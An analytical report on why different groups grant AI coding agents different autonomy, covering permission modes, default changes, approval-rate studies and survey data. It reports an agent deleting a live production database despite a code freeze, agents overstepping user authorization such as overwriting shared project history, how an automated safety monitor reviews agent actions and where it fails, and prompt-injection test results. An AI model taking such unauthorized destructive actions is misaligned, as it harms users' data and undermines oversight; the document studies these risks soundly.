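Replit separated development and production databases for new apps, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Changes went to the development database first, and developers had to move them into production by hand. According to Replit's current documentation, its tool for browsing data opens the production database in read-only mode.

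Some decisions still need technical knowledge. Replit warns that certain database changes can break an app's existing code when somebody publishes an update, and that they need careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss. For example, if an update renames the column that holds children's birth dates, any code that still uses the old name will fail. The parent with the sign-up page might not know what a column is. She could ask the agent whether an update was safe to publish, but she would again have to trust its answer.

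## The view that the stakes of the project decide, with hobbyists as the test

Lemkin played down the loss of his data by saying that the app was only a demo. Many hobbyists could say the same of everything they build. If people give agents more freedom when little depends on the result, then "hobbyist" and "enterprise" are mostly rough labels for how much harm a failure would do. The bank engineer would let an agent run freely and leave its code unread while building a game for her children at the weekend, but would check its work closely at the bank.

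### What a failure costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two changes of the same length, one to the game and one to the bank's software, each have a 1 in 5 chance of containing a fault, and that she needs 30 minutes of close reading to find it. If the game has a fault, a child complains and she spends ten minutes getting the agent to fix it. Skipping the reading therefore loses her two minutes on average, so reading isn't worth the time. A fault in the bank's software takes up 20 hours of her colleagues' time, so skipping the reading loses four hours on average, and she should read that change. At these odds, reading saves time once a fault would take more than two and a half hours to deal with.

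Her skill and tool are the same in both cases, and she reverses her decision only because a fault would do more harm in one than in the other.

The argument works better for code review than for permission prompts. A prompt protects the computer as well as the project, and the computer may hold family photos, saved passwords and work email. An agent in bypass mode could delete the photos even if the game is trivial. Low stakes therefore give a hobbyist a good reason to leave the code unread, but they justify switching off the prompts only if the agent can't reach anything valuable.

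### Karpathy's weekend projects

The term "vibe coding" first described an expert working this way. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, introduced it in a social media post in February 2025. He dictated his requests to Cursor, accepted every change and no longer read the diffs, which show the changed lines. He pasted in error messages without comment, which usually fixed the problem. When it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. He said the code grew beyond his usual comprehension, and that this was "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

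Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, quoted the post in full and turned its last point into advice for beginners. He told them to keep vibe coding to low-stakes projects and to ask whether a bug could cost somebody money or damage a reputation. He also warned them about passwords, access keys, private data, and services that charge by use, which had left some people with bills of thousands of dollars. He advised anyone building something for other people to have a more experienced person look at it first.

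By April 2026 he had a shorter rule, given in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast* (Willison, 2026). He says that vibe coding is completely fine if a bug can hurt only the person who built the program, but that people should take a step back once they ship it to others.

The rule depends on who bears the harm, so it applies equally to experts and beginners. Willison follows it himself. He reports that he had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments by March 2025 and that his collection of such tools reached 244 in 2026. With about 25 years of experience, he could have read the code. His collection is good evidence that skilled people leave code unread when little depends on it, though it reflects only one person's habit.

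A hobby project can still have high stakes. A budgeting script that only its author uses may hold a bank password, so it needs care by Willison's longer list.

### Beyond the weekend

Within weeks, people were using "vibe coding" for any programming with AI, which Willison thought diluted the term. He reports that Karpathy, replying to his article, wrote that definitions would take some time to settle.

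The practice also spread to StrongDM, which sells software that controls access to company systems. The company had a policy that nobody types code, and in 2025, according to Willison, it added a rule that nobody reads the code either. Low stakes do not easily explain this, since a fault in such software could harm its customers.

Willison (2026), in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like*, still calls vibe coding "grossly irresponsible" for software that other people use, but he admits that he no longer reviews every line his agents write, even for production software. He compares this to relying on another team's service without reading its code, though he notes that Claude Code, unlike a team, has no reputation to lose. He also worries that each time unread code turns out fine, he becomes more likely to trust the agent at the wrong moment.

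His stakes had not fallen. He gives the agents' growing reliability as his reason. In the invented example, if the chance of a fault drops from 1 in 5 to 1 in 50, skipping the reading loses the bank 24 minutes on average, while reading takes 30. The engineer could then stop reading without caring any less about the bank's customers. The decision therefore depends on how often people expect the agent to be wrong as well as on the stakes.

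In Fawzy and colleagues' survey of 162 vibe coders, 33% of professionals used vibe coding for production tasks at work, compared with 17% of non-programmers and 15% of novices. This gives a rough idea of how far the practice has moved into professional work, but it doesn't show how much unread code reaches customers, because the survey's definition of vibe coding allowed for reading the code.

### Who does personal work

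The same survey asked where people vibe code, and respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Context | Non-programmers | Novices | Professionals | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby or creative | 64.8% | 53.7% | 35.2% | Yes |
| Personal projects | 55.6% | 72.2% | 59.3% | No |
| Work, including freelance | 27.8% | 31.5% | 68.5% | Yes |
| Education | 20.4% | 38.9% | 33.3% | No |

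The definition of a hobbyist used here covers both hobby or creative use and personal projects, and whether hobbyists are mostly non-programmers depends on which of the two is counted. Hobby or creative use was almost twice as common among non-programmers as among professionals. Personal projects were about equally common in both groups, and the small difference could easily be chance. Recruiting people through creative hobbies will therefore bring in more non-programmers than asking about personal projects, and researchers may then mistake the effect of skill for the effect of low stakes.

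Since 59.3% of professionals had personal projects and 68.5% vibe coded at work, some must have done both. But the survey measured how often people checked code in general, so it doesn't show whether the same person checks less on a personal project.

Usage data from Anthropic have the same gap. In its April 2025 study, students, academics, people building personal projects and people following tutorials accounted for half of the coding conversations, but Anthropic did not give an automation rate for any type of project. In its data from November 2025, Anthropic classed 64% of software development requests on Claude.ai as work, so at most 36% were personal. It rated autonomy at about 3.5 out of 5 both for software development and for help with everyday personal tasks. These ratings give no sign that people leave more decisions to the AI in their private lives, but everyday tasks such as planning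 a household's week are a poor substitute for hobby programming.

### What SWE-chat adds

In the September 2026 version of the SWE-chat dataset, agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code in 41% of the almost 18,000 sessions. Baumann and colleagues call these sessions vibe coding, but the label depends only on who wrote the code, so the people in them may not have worked as Karpathy did. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months.

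Some of the rise may come from changes in who took part. Between the April and September versions, the number of projects grew from 205 to 707, and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. If the newcomers already left more of the writing to agents, agents' overall share of the writing would have risen without anyone changing their habits.

To compare security, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that scans code for known kinds of weakness, on each project before and after every commit. They counted the new warnings in the files that the commit changed.

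| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines |
|---|---|
| Human only | 0.12 |
| Human and agent | 0.15 |
| Agent, at least 99% | 0.47 |

The agent-written commits had about 3.8 times the rate of human-only ones, or roughly one warning per 2,100 lines compared with one per 8,300. The gap is large enough to take seriously, but the ratio is less solid than it looks:

- A third of all the new warnings came from a single rule about GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automatic tasks. It flags projects that refer to an outside component by a label that the component's owner can later point at different code. This is a real weakness, but many people would not think of it as a bug in the program.
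- The rate for all commits together is 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure covers the same commits, agent-written commits can account for only a few percent of the added lines. Human-only commits must then be very large in total, and some may contain copied libraries or generated files. Such files would lower the human rate without the human-written code being any safer.
- Semgrep matches patterns, so a warning doesn't mean that an attacker could exploit the code.

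Many users directed the agent closely instead of accepting whatever it produced. In 36.7% of the agent-written sessions, a model labeled the user an "expert nitpicker", someone who keeps a stable goal and makes precise corrections. This was the most common label. But the model's labels matched human judgments of a user's type in only about 69 of 100 test sessions, and its instructions favored "expert nitpicker" over "other" whenever a user made specific technical demands, even if corrections were rare. The figure therefore doesn't show that these users read every line.

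Users also kept more of the agent's lines in these sessions, 65% compared with 56% when the user and the agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues point out that the agent's work may have been better or the users may have looked at it less closely.

The people in SWE-chat are not a sample of hobbyists, even though the code is public and the logging voluntary. The dataset does not record whether anyone was being paid, but many of the sessions from the repository of Entire, which makes the logging tool, were presumably part of somebody's job. Most of the projects are applications for end users or tools for developers, and some probably have users whom a fault would harm.

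Many hobby projects would also be missing from the data. Entire attaches its logs to commits, so a session leaves no record if the user throws everything away. A toy built over a weekend and never published, which is the kind of project Karpathy described, would not appear either. The 41% and the 3.8 therefore describe early adopters of a logging tool who publish their code. They can't show how freely hobbyists delegate or how safe hobby code is.

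### The same person on different projects

If a project's stakes decide how much autonomy people give coding agents, people should change their habits when they move between projects with different stakes. Some people do, such as Kunsman, the Gusto engineer, who switches out of auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on production infrastructure.

Karpathy wrote most of nanochat, a later project, by hand. Its roughly 8,000 lines of code let people build a small ChatGPT-style model for as little as $100. According to Gizmodo's *Even the inventor of vibe coding says vibe coding can’t cut it*, he tried agents a few times and found them "net unhelpful". He changed his method because the agents couldn't do the work, not because a failure would have been more serious, so this is not another example of the stakes deciding how much autonomy an agent gets.

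The observations by Huang and colleagues also only partly support the view, because half of the developers who were not working on production software still reviewed every change. But they may have been more careful than they would be alone, because researchers were watching them.

SWE-chat offers weak evidence that habits persist. Baumann and colleagues gave each user the label most common among their sessions, and it matched 74.5% of a user's sessions on average. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the label comes from those same sessions. Many users may also have logged only one project, so their stakes never changed.

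In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other respondents did. This may not mean they reviewed the code less, but it makes it hard to argue that high stakes reliably lead to tighter control of the agent.

### Projects that outgrow their low stakes

People who follow Willison's rule still have to notice when it stops applying. The parent with the football club page might start by testing it alone with made-up names. A fault then harms nobody, and leaving the code unread is reasonable. Later she sends the link to 40 families, and the page holds their children's details. A fault that lets a visitor read another child's record can now hurt someone, though it was there from the start. Sharing the link doesn't change the code, so nothing in her work with the agent prompts her to reconsider. By then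 the program may also have grown, so it would take someone else longer to read.

Gaining users, storing private data and going online can each raise the stakes this way, and they don't always happen together. Transformer's *Claude Code is about so much more than coding* describes a writer who had the agent build a personal website, a dashboard for browsing Audible and a script that copies film records from Letterboxd into a notes app. Only the website is meant for other people, but it may be the safest of the three if it collects nothing from visitors, while the script needs care if it holds a password.

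OpenClaw is a personal digital assistant that people run on their own computers. According to Willison, its first line of code dates from November 25, 2025, and by April 2026 hundreds of thousands of people had installed it, although setup required access keys and some technical effort. He thinks they wanted an assistant so much that they overlooked the security risks. Growth this fast can leave a program's makers little time to tighten their checks. But Willison does not say how much of the code anyone had read or describe a particular harm, so OpenClaw is not evidence that habits formed when the stakes were low caused damage.

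Lemkin's experiment with Replit is better documented. Its stakes rose because the app, which he later called a demo, held real records that the agent could delete, not because it gained users. The case fits only partly, because he had noticed that something was at risk and had declared a code freeze. It shows that the label "experiment" is a poor guide to what an agent can destroy, but it doesn't show that people fail to notice when the stakes rise.

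A tool can prevent some of this by limiting what a project can do. In March 2025, Willison recommended that beginners start with Claude Artifacts, which ran small programs in a locked-down part of the web page, loaded only approved libraries and blocked requests to other sites. The parent could have built her form there, but it could not have sent the families' details to a database elsewhere. To add that, she would have had to move the project to another tool, and that would have been a natural time to ask someone to check it.

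## The view that defaults and familiarity produce much of the gap

Claude Artifacts restricted beginners' programs without requiring the beginners to decide anything. The maker of a coding agent similarly chooses the permission mode in which its users' new sessions start. Groups may differ in the autonomy they give agents because their subscription plans have different starting modes, or because some groups have used agents for longer. On this view, the bank engineer would let an agent run as freely at work as at home if both accounts started in the same mode and she had used both for the same length of time.

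### Why a default could matter

In an invented example, two companies start using Claude Code in late August 2026 and change no settings. A six-person startup on the Team plan has agents that run in auto mode, while a bank on the Enterprise plan has agents that ask before most edits and commands. The bank would see far more permission prompts because Anthropic chose different defaults for the two plans, but someone comparing the companies' logs would probably attribute the difference to the bank's caution.

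People can keep the default mode for reasons other than laziness. A new user can't yet judge how often the agent makes mistakes, and may reasonably treat the starting mode as the maker's recommendation.

Claude Code also steers people toward auto mode during a session. According to Anthropic's documentation, a prompt for a shell command in manual mode can include an option to approve the command and switch to auto mode. Users can also choose to continue in auto mode when they approve a plan. Bypass mode takes more effort because users have to enable it before the session starts and accept a warning the first time.

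### The modes in order

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six modes, which run roughly from the least autonomy to the most:

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | What happens to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files | The agent asks the user |
| Plan | Reading, plus exploratory commands that the automated check approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing project files, and simple file commands such as moving or copying | The agent asks the user |
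| Don't ask | Reading and whatever somebody approved in advance | Claude Code refuses it |
| Auto | Everything that the automated check allows | The agent looks for another way |
| Bypass | Nearly everything | A few actions, such as deleting the home folder, still prompt |

"Don't ask" mode, which is meant for automated scripts, doesn't fit the order well. Like bypass mode, it doesn't prompt the user, but it limits the agent to actions somebody allowed beforehand.

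In auto mode, Claude Code first applies any rules from the user or an administrator, then lets the agent read files and edit most files inside the project. A second AI model reviews most other actions, mainly shell commands and anything that uses the network. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that this model sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

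The check covers what the agent does to the computer and other systems, not the quality of its code. It would probably miss the fault in the parent's football club page, which let visitors read other children's records, because the agent introduced it through an ordinary edit to a project file.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, which could matter as much as removing the prompts. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of autonomy, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. In auto mode, the agent presumably makes more of those choices itself.

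### How long the plans had different defaults

The plans first differed in whether their users could choose auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it on March 24, 2026, as a research preview on the Team plan, with Enterprise and API users to follow within days. It reached the Pro plan about two months later (Anthropic, *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026*, 2026). In early June, Anthropic (2026) added it on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Agent Platform and Microsoft Foundry, where users had to switch it on. So in April, a hobbyist on the Pro plan who was tired of permission prompts could write rules, accept edits automatically or bypass the checks, but couldn't choose auto mode.

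The defaults later began to differ by account type. On August 7, Anthropic announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. Enterprise, API and cloud accounts had to opt in, and Anthropic planned to move them over in the following month. According to Anthropic's changelog, cloud platforms switched on September 25 and every remaining plan on September 28.

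| Account | Before August 14, 2026 | August 14 to September 24 | From September 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max and Team | Manual | Auto | Auto |
| Enterprise plan or API key | Manual | Manual | Auto |
| Cloud platforms | Manual | Manual | Auto |

The table covers sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. On October 22, Anthropic updated its announcement to tell Enterprise customers that administrators would get an email before auto mode became the default for their organizations. This probably doesn't reverse the September change, because the update concerned "most Claude apps", where auto mode was to become the default on Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

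Enterprise accounts therefore had a stricter default than Team accounts for about six and a half weeks, which is too short to explain much of the supposed gap between startups and enterprises. This difference can't explain anything observed in 2025, when Claude Code started in manual mode on every plan.

Some companies may still have the stricter default. According to Anthropic's documentation from November 2026, organizations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode. Older versions of Claude Code also keep the earlier defaults, so a company that delays updates may not have received the change. In both cases the default depends on how the company manages risk, which makes it hard to treat defaults as a separate explanation.

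Differences in defaults between tools could explain the gap better than differences between plans. Copilot is more common in large companies, and GitHub sets its defaults independently of Anthropic. A bank whose developers use Copilot and a startup whose developers use Claude Code may therefore start from different settings, whatever plan they have. Testing this would require the starting mode of each tool, for each type of account, on the date of the comparison.

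Even similar modes can carry different risks in different tools. OpenAI's Codex has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode, which roughly correspond to auto and bypass in Claude Code. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both tools against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts in Full Access mode and 5.83% in Auto-review mode. For three Claude models, the rates were 0.09% on average in bypass mode and zero in auto mode. The exact gap may not hold, because Anthropic paid for the test and OpenAI has since updated Auto-review. But if it is roughly right, a Claude Code user in bypass mode faced less danger from this kind of attack than a Codex user with Auto-review's automated check on.

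### What people did when the default was manual

Many people moved away from manual mode while it was the default, which is evidence against the idea that people mostly keep the setting they are given. Besides the 25% of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command.

The 62% counts someone who once told Claude Code to stop asking about a harmless command the same as someone who never sees a prompt. The 25% is better evidence of a deliberate choice because bypass mode takes effort to enable, although a user who saves it as a personal default doesn't have to choose again.

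The share of active command-line users with a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval was also growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. This suggests that defaults matter most at the start and less as people adjust the tool.

Users may keep a permissive default longer than a strict one, though. People notice the setting each time manual mode interrupts them, and auto mode rarely does. So the number of people who left manual mode probably doesn't predict well how many will leave auto mode. Anthropic has not published how many users switched back after August.

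The new default reduces the agent's autonomy for some users. A person in manual mode may have a rule that allows any Python script to run, and a script can do almost anything. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside and sends those commands to the automated check. If a startup's engineers had written more of these rules than a bank's, moving both companies to auto mode would narrow the gap by reducing autonomy at the startup as well as increasing it at the bank.

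### Whether people read the prompts

An earlier count by Anthropic found that users approved 93% of permission prompts, compared with the later 97%, but neither figure measures whether people would notice a dangerous command.

Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

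Testers refused 143 commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, applied to the same commands, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that it had allowed. By subtraction, both allowed about 110 commands.

Testers also grew less attentive. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check refused at the same rate throughout. If this holds in ordinary work, an enterprise that makes its agents ask more often may make its staff less attentive.

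In the invented example, suppose 100 dangerous commands come up at each company. At the rates in the study, the bank's engineers would stop about 14 and the startup's automated check would stop about 89, even though the bank would have many more prompts in its logs.

There are several reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a bank:

- The study supported a change to the product that Anthropic was about to make, and Anthropic designed it.
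- The testers had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer who sees a command aimed at her employer's payments database would probably read it more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.
- Anthropic did not break the results down by employer, programming skill or experience with agents, so they can't show whether enterprise developers catch more than hobbyists or non-programmers.

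The first two make 13.6% an uncertain estimate of what people do at work. The third matters more here, because the study can't compare the four groups even if its estimate is right.

Data from real use point the same way but are harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was as serious as damaging a production system, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, people may choose manual mode for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, which would raise the manual figure even if they read every approval prompt. The sample also included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, so it may leave out many large companies.

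People who do read the prompts could be worse off in auto mode. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what an employee had authorized, and it let 17% through, about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic acknowledges that for people who approve each action carefully, auto mode is "arguably a regression". A bank that employs many such people could be worse off making auto mode its default, even if the average user gains.

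### Experience with the tool

Familiarity could produce a gap between groups even if every account had the same default. In its February 2026 study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise as a steady growth in trust, but adds that part of the rise may come from people changing the manual default to suit preferences they already had.

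If startups adopted Claude Code earlier, more of their sessions would come from experienced users. Suppose that new users approve everything automatically in 20% of sessions and experienced users in 40%. If experienced users account for 70% of sessions at startups and 20% at enterprises (shares invented for this example), the overall rates are 34% and 24%. Startups would look ten points more permissive even though equally experienced users behave the same way in both places. At these two rates, differences in experience alone could not produce a gap of more than 20 points.

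The effect of experience may be smaller than the rise from 20% to 40% suggests. The study covered users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and was published five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Most people don't use an agent that much, and those who do may have been comfortable with automatic approval from the beginning, while more cautious people used the tool less or stopped. The average rate of automatic approval would then rise with the number of sessions even if no individual changed.

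Some evidence comes from changes within single companies. Zup's developers usually moved to autonomous mode as their confidence grew. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic presumably remained the same kind of company over those months, so company type probably doesn't explain the drop. Growing familiarity may explain it, but the models also improved.

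A similar problem affects Anthropic's report that people who use auto mode on Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. Those who switched to auto mode while it was still optional were probably already heavier users, so they might have shipped more anyway.

Anthropic's data may also show an effect of hobby projects. The longest unattended turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026. Anthropic hypothesizes that this happened because the number of users had doubled by mid-February and because people returning from the holidays may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work tasks. If both explanations are right, users' experience and the kind of project were changing at once, and a comparison of hobbyists with enterprise users would have to account for both.

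If many non-programmers are new to coding agents, the familiarity argument predicts that they approve everything automatically less often than professional developers do, contrary to the usual picture. This would fit Anthropic's finding that novices at a task set off fewer actions per prompt than experts. Anthropic did not break down automatic approval by occupation, so this remains a prediction. The new default also weakens it, because newcomers who install Claude Code today start in auto mode.

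### Whether experienced users stop supervising

In the same study, experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people replace step-by-step approval with watching and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, but not every interruption is supervision. When a model sorted the interruptions by reason, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came when the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

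In the survey by Fawzy and colleagues, people with more vibe coding experience checked the code about as often as people with less. Familiarity may therefore explain part of the difference in autonomy without explaining differences in how often people review code.

Nine of the 13 experienced developers whom Huang and colleagues observed in late 2025 reviewed every change. This is compatible with people approving by reflex, because the 97% approval rate concerns the agent's requests to act, whereas Huang and colleagues looked at what the developers did with its code. Wu and colleagues found in their survey that the same person can be careless about requests and careful about code.

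Nine out of 13 is also a very rough estimate of what professionals do. The 13 were not a random sample, and even if they had been, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

The observations are still evidence against defaults and familiarity as a full explanation, because the developers who reviewed every change were those working within their own expertise. A starting mode can determine whether the agent asks before it edits a file, but it doesn't explain why reading the result would be so closely tied to knowing the subject.

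## Where the explanations disagree, and comparisons that could separate them

The five explanations are hard to tell apart because most of them predict the same behavior from typical users. Compared with a typical enterprise, a typical startup takes more risks, has newer code and fewer customers to harm, and probably started using Claude Code earlier. Risk tolerance, the codebase, the stakes and familiarity would all lead it to give agents more autonomy. Skill wouldn't explain a difference between the two, since both mostly employ professional programmers. To find out which explanation is right, we need comparisons in which only some of these factors differ.

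### People using the same tool

If tools, defaults and familiarity produce most of the gap, it should nearly disappear among people who have used the same tool for the same length of time and start in the same mode. Under the other explanations, some of it should remain.

OpenAI has published a study close to this comparison. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares Codex users on personal accounts, on organizational accounts and inside OpenAI during one week in June 2026. Among organizational users, 67.4% never ran two agents at once, compared with 63.9% of individual users and 10.7% of OpenAI's staff. Organizational users were slightly more likely than individual users to use "skills", which are saved instructions for recurring tasks (30.4% against 25.7%).

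On the same tool, the type of account made little difference, while working at OpenAI made a large one. OpenAI's staff know the models well and have no usage limits, which fits the familiarity explanation, but their employer also wants them to use agents. The organizational accounts include both Business and Enterprise plans, so a small startup and a bank can be in the same category. Running several agents at once is also different from leaving each one alone for longer, and Johnston and colleagues did not compare approval settings.

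Comparing only people in the same permission mode can hide part of the difference between groups. If a bank's administrator requires manual mode because the bank is cautious, that caution limits its engineers' autonomy through the setting. A study that compared them only with startup engineers in manual mode might find no difference and wrongly conclude that the bank's caution didn't matter. The study would need to separate modes chosen by the tool's maker from modes chosen by an administrator or the user.

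### One person at work and at home

The stakes, codebase and risk-tolerance explanations all predict that the bank engineer will give an agent more freedom on her children's game than at work. The skill explanation predicts little change if she knows both subjects well, and the defaults explanation predicts a change only if her two accounts start in different modes or she has used one for longer.

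Wu and colleagues surveyed developers about how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and any tendency of individual developers to be strict in some activities and relaxed in others.

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) used AI models to place answers from their Microsoft survey on a scale from no AI to full automation. The type of task, the developers' feelings about it and their personal traits together explained about 7% of the variation. Adding each developer's general tendency toward more or less automation raised this to 49%. The developers all work at Microsoft, so company-wide policy can't account for the differences between them.

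Developers with more AI experience accepted more autonomy, but years in software made no detectable difference. Feeling accountable for a task did not predict the overall level of autonomy. Developers who felt accountable were only less likely to let the AI go beyond suggestions and produce the work, so the finding gives limited support to the argument about personal blame. Some of the survey questions were also about what developers wanted over the next one to three years, not what they did.

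Neither survey compared work with personal projects. Anthropic's usage data allow a rough comparison, because personal use of Claude Code rises at weekends. Anthropic found that backend architecture, API debugging and data storage declined most at weekends, while AI agent design, quantitative trading and games grew most. Anthropic did not report whether people also delegated more. Even if they did, weekend users may be different people, so a useful comparison would track the same people from Friday to Saturday.

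### Equal experience and similar tasks

If skill explains the differences between groups, group labels should matter little once researchers account for what people know and what they are doing, whereas if risk tolerance explains them, employees of cautious companies should still differ from others. In the survey of vibe coders by Fawzy and colleagues, group membership no longer predicted how often people checked code once the statistical model included experience, though the estimates were imprecise.

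In Anthropic's expertise report, agents took about 2.4 times as many actions per prompt in expert sessions as in novice ones. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, the task's value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up its five-point expertise scale added only about 9%, which comes to about 41% over four steps. Much of the raw gap therefore seems to come from experts doing different work or using different models. The controls did not include employer size, so the analysis can't show whether a bank's engineer and a startup's engineer with equal expertise would differ.

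### Four cases that break the usual pairing

The explanations' predictions differ more for people who combine features of different groups. The table shows what each explanation would predict if it alone mattered.

| Explanation | Non-programmer inside an enterprise | Veteran engineer at a startup | Enterprise team on a new codebase | Professional on a hobby project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Company limits and reviews apply | Long runs, light review | Same limits as the company's other teams | Long runs, light review |
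| Codebase | Long runs on a new script, short ones on an old system | Long runs while the code is new | Long runs, as at a startup | Long runs if the project is new |
| Skill | Code unread, with longer runs if she knows the subject | Long runs, with the ability to read the result | Same habits as on old code the team knows equally well | Same habits as at work on familiar subjects |
| Stakes | Depends on who relies on the result | Closer review once customers depend on the product | Light review until release | Long runs, code mostly unread |
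| Defaults and familiarity | Starting mode, with few changes if she is new to agents | Depends on experience with agents, not years of programming | Same as other teams with the same tool and experience | Same as at work if both accounts start in the same mode |

The enterprise team on a new codebase is a good test of the codebase explanation. If that explanation is right, the team should behave like a startup even after release. Comparing an engineer's work with her hobby project separates skill and defaults from the other three explanations, but it can't separate stakes from company risk tolerance, because she leaves both behind when she goes home. A trivial project inside the bank, such as a page showing the canteen menu, would be a better test of those two. She would leave its code unread if only the stakes matter, but if company rules matter, she would still have to follow them.

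Evidence on non-programmers inside enterprises is mostly about adoption. At firms where OpenAI had good job-title data, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's combined ChatGPT and Codex output, but only 1.9% of the average legal employee's. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of non-developers using Codex on organizational accounts rose 189-fold from August 2025, presumably from a small base. Some of this use isn't programming, since sales, marketing and recruiting staff often had Codex produce documents.

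*Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025) reports interviews with designers, product staff and engineers who used AI coding tools to build user interfaces. Sixteen had used Cursor, but only four of the participants were classed as software engineers, so at least 12 Cursor users had other job titles. Some of these users, such as designer-developers, could probably code. Garner Health's company-wide auto mode shows that a company can give non-engineers a permissive setting. None of these sources measures how long the agents ran for non-programmers or whether anyone read the code.

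There is less evidence about veteran engineers at startups. Neither JetBrains nor Augment Code has published figures that combine experience with company size. The Microsoft survey suggests that years in software matter less than experience with AI, but that finding may not hold at a company with ten staff. These sources can't separate a veteran's habits from a startup's, though other studies may cover this group.

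The nearest evidence on enterprise teams working on new code comes from three developers whom Huang and colleagues watched doing exploratory work for their employers. Two of them, one improving a dashboard tutorial and the other debugging an object-detection interface, did not necessarily read the agent's code. The third, debugging a data pipeline, reviewed every change. The first two were working outside their expertise, so their behavior fits the skill explanation as well as the codebase one. Huang and colleagues classified the tasks by purpose rather than by the age of the code, and exploratory work doesn't always involve new code.

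The same study includes two professionals working on personal side projects. One project was an app that displays file histories, and the other was apparently a card game (the paper's list names one participant twice). Both developers reviewed every change. The agent averaged 1.1 steps per prompt for one and 3.5 for the other, compared with 1.3 to 5.0 for the five developers working on production software. There is no sign that the two loosened their control on hobby projects, but they are only two people, and Karpathy and Willison have described not reading their own low-stakes code.

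### The August 2026 change of default

Anthropic's staggered rollout of auto mode is a natural experiment because it changed the default for some users before others. The Team plan switched on August 14, 2026 and the Enterprise plan on September 28, so only Team users had the new default in between.

A difference-in-differences comparison, the method used in the Cursor study, would use the Enterprise plan to estimate how the Team plan would have changed anyway. Suppose a researcher measures the average number of actions an agent takes between human interventions, counting each approval as an intervention. The numbers below are invented.

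| Plan | Before August 14 | During the window | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 6 | 11 | +5 |
| Enterprise | 4 | 5 | +1 |
| Gap between plans | 2 | 6 | +4 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract each plan's earlier figure from its later one. Team rose by five actions and Enterprise by one.
2. Treat the Enterprise rise as the change that would have happened on both plans without the new default, for example because the model improved.
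3. Subtract it from the Team rise. The remaining four actions are the estimated effect of the default.

The new default would then explain four of the six actions separating the plans during the window. It couldn't explain the other two, because the plans already differed by two when both started in manual mode. Enterprise's own switch on September 28 can be used to check this. If the default has the same effect there, Enterprise should rise from five to about nine actions, and the gap should shrink back to two.

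The most serious risk to the estimate is that the plans have different customers, who might have changed at different rates anyway. A researcher could check whether autonomy changed at the same rate on both plans from April to early August. If it was already rising faster among Team users, the estimate would be too high.

On August 7, a week before the default changed, Anthropic also stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for the automated check, which could have led some of them to choose auto mode themselves. In the same announcement, it told Enterprise customers that their turn was coming, so some may have changed their habits early.

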